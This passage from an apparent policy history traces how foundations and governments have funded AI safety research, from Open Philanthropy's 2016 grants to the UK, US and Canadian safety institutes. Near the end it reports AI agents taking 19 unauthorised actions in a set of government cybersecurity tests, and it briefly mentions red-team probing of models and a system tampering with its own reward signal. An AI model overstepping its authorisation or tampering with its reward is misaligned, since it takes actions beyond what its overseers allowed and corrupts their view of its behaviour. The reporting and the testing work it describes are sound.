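Reviewers' scores rose at first as proposals became more novel, then fell for the most novel fifth. A linear fit put the most novel proposals 2.7 points below the least novel on a ten-point scale, after controlling for the subject, the applicant's record and features such as the proposal's length. The NIH was funding fewer than one in six applications at the time, so a much smaller penalty could have kept a proposal from being funded there.

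Using better-informed reviewers might not solve the problem. Reviewers who worked closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than those who worked furthest from it, probably because they noticed more of its flaws.

The estimate for novelty is less secure than the one for expertise. It uses only 689 of the 2,130 reviews, because the researchers had full background information only on applicants from the host university. They could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they could not rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average. Even if they are, a funder looking for rare, large successes might still want some of them. Each reviewer gave a proposal a single score for its impact, and a project with a 5% chance of transforming treatment could reasonably get a low score from every reviewer.

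The medical school was neither a state agency nor a foundation, and its reviewers had no voters or shareholders to please. A foundation that leaves its decisions to expert panels should therefore expect them to be about as cautious as the NIH, even if the law allows it to take more risk. Open Philanthropy avoided this by letting programme officers and a couple of approvers decide, so its grants depended heavily on a few people's judgement.

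### Where science donors give

Most science donors show little sign of hunting for neglected ideas. *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (Murray, 2013) covers the 50 American universities that spent the most on research. Gifts, foundation grants and endowment income paid for almost 30% of that research. Murray examined whether donors filled gaps in government funding or added to what the government already funded.

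Large donors to science mostly added to government funding rather than filling gaps in it. Medicine received 57% of the money from science gifts of more than $10 million, compared with 35% of federal research money for universities. The physical sciences, mathematics and computer science together received 4% of the donors' money and 14% of the government's. Donors also gave a disproportionate share to the ten leading universities. Murray concluded that few philanthropists even seemed to look for gaps.

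She found exceptions. The Gates Foundation transformed the funding of malaria research. After the Bush administration restricted federal money for human embryonic stem cell research in 2001, private donors gave Harvard's new stem cell institute $40 million in less than two years. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen helped pay for a radio telescope to search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, and gave more when California and the federal government cut their support in 2008. In all these cases governments were unable or unwilling to pay enough, which is where Karnofsky would have expected a donor to be most useful.

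Murray's figures measure which fields donors choose, not how risky the research is. A gift to a cancer centre can pay for a very risky experiment. HHMI encourages its scientists to take risks, but it works in some of the best-funded fields of science in the world, and Murray classed it among the donors who reinforce government spending. Her broad fields can also hide gaps in funding, since research on malaria, for example, is counted as medicine. Her comparison of fields covers only very large gifts from individuals, who may have different preferences from professional foundations. However, seven of the ten foundations that gave the most to these universities also concentrated on applied research, most of it medical.

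A much larger study, *Mapping philanthropic support of science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2024), appeared eight years after Open Philanthropy made its decision. It used American tax records to trace nearly a million grants to universities and research institutions between 2010 and 2019. About 35% of the grants stayed in the donor's home state, compared with an expected 5% if donors ignored geography. Even 27 large foundations with an explicit mission to advance research gave 30% of their money, on average, within their own states. The institutions that received the most from philanthropy also tended to receive the most from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency.

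The tax records are better evidence that foundations are patient. Foundations kept 68% of their recipients from one year to the next, fewer than the NSF's 78%, but after nine years they still supported 40% of them, compared with 32% for the NSF. However, the typical donor gave the same amount in the seventh year as in the first, whereas a funder looking for a few big successes would presumably give more to the projects that were working. Shekhtman and colleagues warned that such stability may reflect inertia.

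Their data cannot settle the matter, because they record which institution received each grant but not which scientist. Nine years of grants to one university might have gone to nine different laboratories. The totals also include money for buildings and teaching, and donors earmark only 30% to 40% of their gifts to universities for research.

Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2025) took a more favourable view in *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*. They argued that philanthropy had made American research more creative and effective, but that donors and the government needed to work together better for the country to benefit fully. Joshua Graff Zivin, a co-author, also worked on the HHMI study. The evidence that philanthropy makes research more creative comes partly from studies like that one, so the claim applies best to donors who use HHMI's methods.

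Large gifts to computing have followed the pattern Murray described. In 2018 Stephen Schwarzman, chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $350 million for a new college of computing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). That gift to a rich university was more than 40 times what Open Philanthropy had committed to AI risk by the time of its Berkeley grant in 2016.

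All this supports Reich's doubt that foundations use their freedom. Any of them could adopt HHMI's rules, but Murray cites a 1999 survey of 8,000 foundations in which only about 300 had a primary interest in science and engineering. HHMI's record is therefore no reason to think that donors in general would step in if a government stopped funding risky research.

### Starting a field and handing it over

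Karnofsky also wanted philanthropy to build a research field, which takes more than a few bold grants. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for precedents in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). It covered bioethics, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, environmentalism, animal advocacy, geriatrics, cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build things with molecule-sized machines).

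His main finding was that funders had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that these often worked. To start an academic subject, for example, a donor can pay for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. Similarly, few of the strategies in the casebook of 100 successful foundation projects had struck Karnofsky as intricate or clever, and he suspected that the choice of sector mattered most. If so, a funder of AI risk could succeed with an ordinary plan, provided that AI risk was the right problem to work on.

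A donor cannot estimate how often field-building succeeds from Muehlhauser's eight cases, some of which he studied much less thoroughly than others. He did examine failures as well as successes, using cryonics and molecular nanotechnology to show how a young field can go wrong. Both were speculative ideas about future technology that most scientists doubted, which makes them uncomfortably similar to AI risk as it looked in 2016.

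A foundation that starts a field may hope that a richer funder will take it over, just as early foundations hoped governments would take over the programmes they piloted. American science as a whole went through such a change. In the nineteenth century, wealthy patrons paid for much of the country's basic research, while the government supported mainly practical work such as geological and coastal surveys. The Second World War reversed their roles. Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* made the case for federal research funding, was president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation. But he gave philanthropy little place in the report, partly because he believed only the federal government could now pay for research on the necessary scale, according to the National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020).

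Nuclear security is a closer parallel to AI risk, because it also concerns a catastrophe that people hope will never happen. The MacArthur Foundation began funding the field in the 1980s. It helped fund the research and policy work that led to the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. A foundation could pay for experts to study the problem before it became urgent, but only a government could reach an agreement with Moscow and destroy the missiles. It is hard to say how much credit the donors deserve, since the danger was plain by late 1991 and Congress might have acted without the research they funded. Open Philanthropy later commissioned a study of philanthropy's role in the field from the historian Paul Rubinson.

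MacArthur funded nuclear security work for about 40 years and then stopped. In 2015 it reorganised much of its giving around a few "big bets", time-limited programmes with ambitious goals. The nuclear programme had $100 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, and concentrated on reducing the supply of material that could go into weapons. The political climate turned against it when the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. Outside evaluators could see no clear path from the work to its intended results. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the foundation decided after a midpoint review to wind the programme down, and announced the change in early 2021.

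MacArthur's exit from nuclear security was a serious loss for a small field. By its own estimate, the foundation had supplied around 45% of the philanthropic money for independent groups working on nuclear issues, mostly in the United States. In Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said that nuclear security was having more trouble than the other fields the foundation was leaving. MacArthur eased the loss with more than $30 million in parting grants, and many of the main organisations made progress in finding other money. Even so, evaluators for the foundation noted that it had left "at a sensitive moment", when global risks were heightened.

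MacArthur behaved much as a disciplined risk-taker should. It set a goal, checked its progress and stopped when the goal looked out of reach. But the organisations it had supported for decades still had work to do, and they could not hold it to account for leaving. A legislature can also cut a programme, as happened with Allen's telescope, but the people who lose the money can at least lobby and vote.

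### What to expect from a foundation in 2016

In May 2016, this research gave little reason to expect foundations in general to fund work on AI risk. Even the donors who did fund it partly fit the pattern of giving to leading universities, since Leverhulme chose Cambridge and Open Philanthropy gave its largest grant of the year to Berkeley.

The same observer could have expected more from a single foundation that set out to be different. The HHMI study supported that expectation only if the grants were long and flexible rather than short and tied to fixed projects, so much depended on the terms Open Philanthropy offered.

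It was also unclear how well HHMI's results would apply to AI risk. Biologists can eventually find out in the laboratory whether a risky idea works, and other scientists cite the successes. In 2016, nobody could test a safety method on a transformative AI system, because no such system existed. A patient funder might therefore support a mistaken line of research for a long time without finding out.

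An observer in 2016 could not have foreseen MacArthur's departure, but the foundation's big bets already had time limits, which showed that a funder might leave a field even after three decades. A new field that relied on one couple's money faced the same risk. It was reasonable to expect Tuna and Moskovitz to get the work started and support it for years, but prudent to look early for a second donor or a government that could share the cost.

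## Work that universities did not reward

A patient donor can build a research field only if capable people want to join it. In 2016 most people with the skills to work on AI safety were in universities or company laboratories, and few had thought much about it. Karnofsky believed that their careers gave them little reason to, and that a donor could change this.

### Why researchers stayed away

In machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, researchers build their reputations at conferences more than in journals. Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, made this point in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Conference reviewers can easily judge a method that beats earlier ones on a standard test. A paper on controlling a machine that nobody had built yet had no such test to pass, and reviewers were likely to find it speculative. A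 student who needed several accepted papers to get an academic job had good reason to choose another topic.

AI safety was also not an established academic field. Even years later, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory could find no authoritative AI safety journal and no single category for the subject in the main research repositories. A department that wanted to hire in a recognised area would not have considered it. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its first call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), that AI researchers had concentrated on making AI effective. The institute thought this had been the right priority, but that AI was now successful enough for researchers to work on making it "robust and beneficial" too.

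Some researchers also worried about their reputations. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that MIRI, the small institute that had taken the risks seriously for longest and done much to publicise them, often communicated in an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way. As a result, mainstream researchers had become more dismissive, or avoided technical safety work for fear that colleagues would associate them with MIRI.

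Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that the fields of AI and machine learning, "culturally and institutionally", gave researchers little incentive to engage with AI risk. He based this mainly on conversations and gave no figures on hiring or publication.

### Twenty-five conversations

By May 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff had held 25 of the 35 conversations they had requested with researchers outside their circle. About three quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest with students or junior researchers. Karnofsky reported that the staff had met fewer strong sceptics than expected. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, and most seemed to broadly support his aims.

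The sample probably made the field look friendlier than it was. A few prominent researchers whom the staff thought might be highly sceptical declined to speak to them. Those who agreed may have been polite because they were talking to a possible funder. The conversations were often short, and because they were confidential, outsiders could not check his summary.

They are better evidence that researchers had not thought about the risks than of why they had not. A professor might ignore a subject because it would not help her students find jobs, or because she thought it was silly. Money can fix only the first problem, and Karnofsky's summary does not distinguish between the two.

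### Three hundred applications

The response to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals suggests that a lack of money was at least part of the problem. It was the first call on the subject aimed at mainstream academics, and nearly 300 teams applied despite the short notice. According to Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation, they asked for almost $100 million, about 14 times what the institute gave out. About one team in eight won a grant.

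But researchers can apply for a grant without caring much about its stated purpose. Open Philanthropy, which had helped run the competition, thought the proposals were strong overall, but that far fewer were very strong than the institute's reviewer poll had implied. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff said they had become more worried about proposals that mentioned safety but in practice continued work the researchers would have done anyway.

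The terms may also have put off some of the best applicants. The institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. Some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, perhaps because the sums were too small to justify the paperwork. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks that now dominates AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

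After a year and a half, the institute could point to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Dewey, who had helped administer the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, who might well have done similar work anyway. Dewey had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements. If they are roughly right, about a third of the grants were the kind a field-builder would want, which is a good result for a funder who expects most projects to fail.

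### Why expert silence stopped counting

Karnofsky once took experts' lack of interest in AI risk as a sign that the worry was misplaced. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled first encountering the argument about AI risk in 2007 and asking why so few people with relevant expertise shared the concern. He guessed that they had strong reasons for being unconcerned and did not bother to reply. One possible reason was the difference between tools and agents. A program that only suggests a route, for example, does not act in the world to reach a goal of its own, so perhaps advanced AI could be equally harmless.

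He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers, watched how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in 2015. By September 2016 he believed that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks. The risks combined technical and social questions, had no clear connection to any near-term problem, and did not naturally belong to any branch of computer science. On this view, experts were silent because the question was nobody's job, not because they had examined the argument and found it wrong.

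This is a plausible explanation for silence, but it does not rebut the experts who had thought about the risks and disagreed. Open Philanthropy looked for such experts during its 2015 investigation. Its staff contacted senior computer scientists and read an online debate about Bostrom's book, and they found the objections in that debate largely unconvincing. However, the staff were judging objections to a cause they were considering funding, and Karnofsky listed the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations. Supporters of almost any fringe idea can also claim that no existing field is qualified to judge it.

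Karnofsky had also once distrusted projects without "feedback loops", in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. After reading about the history of philanthropy, he came to think that careful reasoning could sometimes achieve a great deal without them. In AI safety, Open Philanthropy had neither an established body of experts to consult nor early results to learn from. Dewey partly addressed the lack of early results by measuring the growth of the field, although a field can grow without making anyone safer.

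### Professors, students and places to meet

In 2017, Dewey described building a research field as a chicken-and-egg problem with several parts. A field needs professors who can take on students, students who want to work on its problems, and meetings where both can find out which questions matter. He thought machine learning already had people with the right skills, so money could have a direct effect. He was much less sure how to build a field of AI strategy, the study of what governments and companies should do about advanced AI, because no academic discipline had people with the necessary mix of knowledge.

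Open Philanthropy began by funding professors. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes a five-year grant to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which also included professors at Cornell and the University of Michigan. Staff hoped that the centre would help curious researchers learn about the subject and let those already committed spend more time on it. A well-funded centre at a major university would also help establish safety as a normal part of AI research. Russell's standing mattered because staff knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks.

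Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. But most of the money he had was already allocated, and he did not plan to announce a centre without much more. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait months for the result of a very competitive public application. It provided money quickly and committed it for five years, which would make it easier to recruit people.

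Open Philanthropy staff gave the centre a 50% chance of spending at least $2 million a year within two years while earning a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers. They were evidently satisfied with its progress, because in January 2021 they recommended another $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Open Philanthropy made a second large academic grant in 2017, to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal. Russell had also argued for wording similar to the Future of Life Institute's in a National Science Foundation call for proposals, and staff concluded that senior academics like him had more influence over such calls than they had thought.

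A grant to a professor usually pays for students too, but their choice of topic then depends on the professor's interests. Fellowships pay students directly, which gives them more freedom to choose. Open Philanthropy chose its first seven fellows in 2018 from more than 180 applicants and committed about $1.2 million to them over five years. It told them to think for themselves about which research would be most valuable, and planned to bring them together once or twice a year. Some were known for quite different work, including Noam Brown, who had built the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker.

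The money was only part of the attraction. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) offered a $40,000 annual stipend plus tuition, and invited students who already had funding to apply if they liked the community. Those students could do a doctorate without the fellowship, but it could change what they worked on and whom they talked to.

Researchers had nowhere to present the work, and workshops were meant to fix that. Open Philanthropy held one for its grantees and possible grantees, and Dewey thought the academics who came took up the problems quickly. Workshops at the big machine-learning conferences could reach many more people. The Future of Life Institute's programme had already helped pay for one that Jacob Steinhardt organised at a leading conference in 2016. That summer, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed questions for researchers in terms they already used.

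Training programmes later offered a way into the field that did not depend on universities. BlueDot Impact runs introductory online courses, and ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) matches early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy funded both and also gave grants to help people change careers. Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that BlueDot had trained more than 4,500 people and that MATS reported that 80% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety and security. Many of those alumni might have entered the field without MATS, since people who apply already want such a career.

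By then, some donors had begun to worry that the people they trained would leave for AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* pay tuition and a stipend for five years. Fellows must pledge to give half their pay to charity if they join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic within two years of finishing, even if they work on safety there. The institute is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme. Such a pledge would have made little sense in 2016, when it was hard to find students who wanted to do the work.

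### How much the field grew

Two areas of safety research have grown especially fast. The first, learning from human feedback, trains an AI system towards goals that programmers cannot easily write down. People compare pairs of the system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the system learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The second area, mechanistic interpretability, is the attempt to work out which calculations inside a neural network produce its behaviour.

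The table below combines two counts. The first comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 project that used a language model to classify the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The second comes from a 2026 dataset based on keyword searches of arXiv, where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication.

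| Year | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of accepted papers | arXiv papers on learning from human feedback | arXiv papers on mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | – | 34 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 25 | 69 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 43 | 81 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 275 | 125 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 1,010 | 257 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,777 | 657 |
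| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

Universities and conferences clearly reward safety work now. In 2026 about one paper in 12 at ICLR and ICML was about safety, compared with one in 300 at the three conferences in 2019. The change took longer than some supporters expected. The president's message in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) celebrated the institute's part in helping the "beneficial-AI movement go mainstream", but in 2019 the three conferences accepted only nine safety papers in total.

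All these figures depend on what counts as safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put it at about 2% of all AI research between 2017 and 2022, which is higher than the conference figures for those years, but its definition included algorithmic fairness and gender bias. A later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety-related articles and still called them a small fraction of the total. Many of the 1,777 papers from 2025 in the arXiv searches have little to do with preventing a catastrophe, because companies now routinely use human feedback to make chatbots more helpful.

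### Foundations or ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after the three conferences in the count had chosen that year's papers. About 95% of the safety papers counted came later. ChatGPT and its successors gave researchers capable systems to study and companies a commercial incentive to make AI follow instructions. These systems and this incentive would have drawn people into the field even if no foundation had spent anything.

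Safety's share of conference papers nearly tripled between 2019 and 2022. It would have reached about 3.9% in 2026 if it had kept growing at the same percentage rate, or about 1.8% if it had kept adding the same number of percentage points each year. By this rough calculation, more than half of the actual 8.3% comes from the faster growth after ChatGPT on either assumption. The earlier trend is unreliable because it starts from nine papers, and foundations do not deserve all the credit for it.

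Companies also did some of the most important early work. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an influential paper on learning from human feedback. Dewey praised the collaboration and said that Open Philanthropy had no direct part in it, although the organization had recently begun to fund OpenAI. Interpretability also received little dedicated funding. The arXiv dataset's companion list of grants includes only about $1 million specifically for it, though that figure excludes fellowships and general support that may have paid for such work.

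In 2025 staff at Open Philanthropy, the main foundation in the field, wrote that progress in AI had "significantly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety". They did not claim that the foundation had caused the boom, and they admitted that they had been slow to recognise how much more valuable technical safety work was becoming. The foundation was therefore behind during some of the field's fastest growth, though its staff said they were catching up.

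The best evidence for the foundations comes from before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's fellowship had more than 175 applicants in 2019 and more than 380 in 2020. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) lists four fellows from 397 applicants, so by then many more students were interested than Open Philanthropy was willing to support. It added eleven fellows in 2022, bringing the total across five classes to 40, at a cost of about $8.7 million.

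Forty students cannot account for hundreds of papers a year, but the timing of their training may have mattered. Someone who began a doctorate in 2018 would have been finishing at about the time ChatGPT appeared, ready to supervise newcomers and review their papers. A funder who started in 2023 could not have supplied that experience with any amount of money. This is the strongest argument for having funded students early. Testing it would require more than counting papers, because someone would have to trace how many of the later ones had authors or supervisors whom a foundation had once supported.

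### The theory of idealised agents

Philanthropic money brought only some kinds of safety research into the universities. MIRI's main programme, which it called "agent foundations", was a mathematical theory of how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions. One problem in the programme was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner lacks the computing power to check, such as "the trillionth digit of pi is a seven".

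Open Philanthropy made an unusual effort to judge this work in 2016. MIRI picked five recent results, four of them written up as papers. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each paper, and staff also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. One paper was so specialised that staff found only one outside reviewer for it, and that reviewer was impressed. But overall, the advisers compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

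MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable but suggested that the importance of the results might be hard to judge from the papers alone. Both sides were describing a problem Karnofsky had identified, which was that nobody was clearly qualified to decide.

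Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI is a clear example of a foundation backing research that universities would not reward. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, partly because its own assessment might be wrong and partly because traditional funders were unlikely to support such work. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years.

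The money kept the research going but did not make it an academic field. Agent foundations barely appears in the arXiv counts before 2024, and in that year MIRI itself shifted from technical research to communications and policy. The theory had no obvious use in a product, and researchers could not easily test it on language models. In 2016 the advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. AI has since developed along those lines, so academics who did not take up agent foundations may have been right.

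## What governments were expected to avoid, and what they have funded since

Universities did not take up MIRI's theory of idealised agents, so the work depended on private donors. Governments had research budgets far larger than Open Philanthropy's and could have funded this or any other early work on AI safety. Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that interested government funders "appear to operate under heavy constraints", but did not specify them. His April essay and the research on science funding point to voters and legislatures who want spending justified, expert reviewers who dislike unusual ideas, and budgets that last only a year.

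### What each constraint predicts

Officials have to defend how they spend public money, and in 2016 a grant to study how to control machines that nobody had built would have been easy to mock in a legislature. If fear of ridicule was the main obstacle, governments would have avoided funding the work while AI risk sounded like science fiction, then spent freely once voters and newspapers took it seriously.

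Cautious reviewers would be a more lasting obstacle. Public agencies usually rank applications by expert panels' scores, and the experiment at an American medical school suggests that these panels give lower scores to the most novel proposals. Public alarm about AI would not change how reviewers score applications, so even a worried government might keep funding familiar methods.

Yearly budgets mainly hurt slow work. The American fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, but Congress did not finish the spending bills until the end of January, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The money was still not ready to spend in late March, when *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) listed the year's spending plan for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as under review by the executive branch. An established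 laboratory can manage such a delay, but it would be much harder for a new institute trying to recruit people from AI companies.

### The White House in 2016

The Obama administration looked into AI risk in the same months that Open Philanthropy did. The White House's science office held a workshop on safety and control in June 2016, asked the public for comments, and published a report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in October. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces the passages on long-term risk and some of the comments.

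The government committee concluded in its report that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best preparation was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

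This argument makes sense for regulation, since there was little to regulate in 2016, but it works less well for research. Some of the problems that worried Karnofsky, such as a system tampering with its own reward signal, might appear only in systems far more capable than those of 2016, so fixing flaws in existing products would not necessarily help with them. However, the committee also recommended longer-term research in the same passage. The report is therefore evidence that officials gave the subject a low priority, but not that they thought it unsuitable for public funding.

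The committee's forecast was also closer to Karnofsky's than it sounds. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that human-level general AI was at least decades away. But it also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave such systems at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Taken at face value, that survey gave as much reason to expect powerful AI soon as Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance by 2036. Karnofsky thought a modest probability of such an enormous change was a reason to spend money at once, while the committee saw a similar probability as a reason to watch and wait.

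President Obama said much the same in an interview with *Wired*. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers. He thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general AI approaching over three or five decades, so that people would have time to work out what to do. A funder who wanted to build a research field could not wait for such a signal, since the field might take 10 or 15 years to grow.

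Officials did hear requests for public funding. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI told them that public money could help researchers teach AI systems their users' values before serious problems arose. Stephen Smith, writing for the main American association of AI researchers, called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and funding to support it, but he also said that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. Other respondents thought the whole subject was a distraction. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and school debating clubs. An agency head who read these comments could have defended a programme on the reliability of AI systems quite easily, but would have found few respectable allies for one on catastrophic loss of control.

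In 2016 no American agency had a programme devoted to catastrophic risk from AI, though public money could fund relevant work, usually under another description. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already supporting Russell, and in August 2016 it announced a programme to make AI systems explain their decisions to their users. A federal research plan published alongside the White House report made safety and security one of its seven strategies and discussed the problem of giving AI the right goals.

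Karnofsky expected this to change eventually, writing that if transformative AI came very close, many people would be "intensely aware of both the potential benefits and risks" and would work to manage them. His view implied that governments would probably act late and that a philanthropist could be most useful before they did.

### Britain's taskforce and institute

Britain was the first country to spend heavily on AI safety. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large general-purpose models used in chatbots like ChatGPT. Ministers initially wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt the technology as well as make it safe. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and focused it on the risks of the most advanced models. That November Sunak turned it into the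 AI Safety Institute, which the next government renamed the AI Security Institute.

The AI Security Institute mostly studies models that companies have already built or are about to release. Its staff try, for instance, to get a model to help with a cyberattack or the production of a biological weapon, and check whether its safeguards hold. The institute also does research on safeguards, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and control. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to leading models, and a structure within government that lets it operate like a startup.

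Testing can quickly show officials things they need to know. In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute* noted that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In July 2026 the institute ran cybersecurity tests on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs over four days, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. It found no resulting real-world harm.

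In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the purpose as research, tests of new systems, and technical standards for reducing risk. The same package included £165 million for defence against biological threats, £60 million for a national cyber shield and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems. The institute's share was less than a third of the £415 million total, and most of the rest would protect against attacks whether or not AI had helped with them.

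The timing supports the idea that governments respond to public concern. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new money to the security incidents of the previous months, which had increased the pressure on governments to act. Sunak's taskforce is a less clear case, because although ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject by April 2023, few British voters were asking for an institute to test it. Sunak could have waited much longer without losing political support. Still, he acted only after the technology had become famous, and a funder in 2016 who waited for that would have lost seven years.

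### Public money for alignment research

The institute also pays outside researchers to work on alignment. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, partly from partners including the Canadian government's institute, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. The project invited proposals from machine learning and from other fields such as complexity theory (the study of which problems computers can solve efficiently), game theory and cognitive science.

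Some of this research resembles the work that Open Philanthropy's advisers found hard to judge in 2016. A proof about when a weak judge can reliably supervise a much stronger AI system has no immediate use in a product, and may never have one. The Alignment Project shows that a state body can choose to fund such research. But its grants are small compared with the institute's funding, and companies and foundations provide some of the grant money, so the project is a poor guide to what the British state would do alone.

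America's National Science Foundation had tried a similar arrangement in 2023, when it invited proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures helped fund. That October it announced $10.9 million for the first 11 projects. The researchers were to find ways to guarantee the safety of systems that learn from data, even in conditions their designers did not foresee.

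Cautious reviewers have less effect in a separate programme, because safety proposals compete only with one another. In a general competition for AI funding, a panel could reject all of them. The National Science Foundation could have set aside the money without a donor, so the programme may not have depended on Open Philanthropy's contribution, but the offer probably made it easier for officials to approve. The call for proposals came out only about three months after ChatGPT, which is very fast for a federal agency and suggests that planning began before ChatGPT succeeded.

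The programme took applications in two rounds, the second in January 2024. The grants were useful to professors who already wanted to do the work, but a new field needs more lasting support than two rounds can provide.

### The American, Canadian and Australian institutes

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 with about $10 million. In 2024 the institute appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Karnofsky had listed Christiano's ideas in May 2016 among the technical problems worth funding. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

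CAISI's budget barely changed. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, of which CAISI could have up to $10 million. In June 2026 Gates and Szakal presented a request to raise the centre's spending from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, even though the administration wanted to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Officials justified the proposed increase mainly as a way to speed up innovation and secure American dominance over foreign competitors. The planned work included tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and analysis of China's best models.

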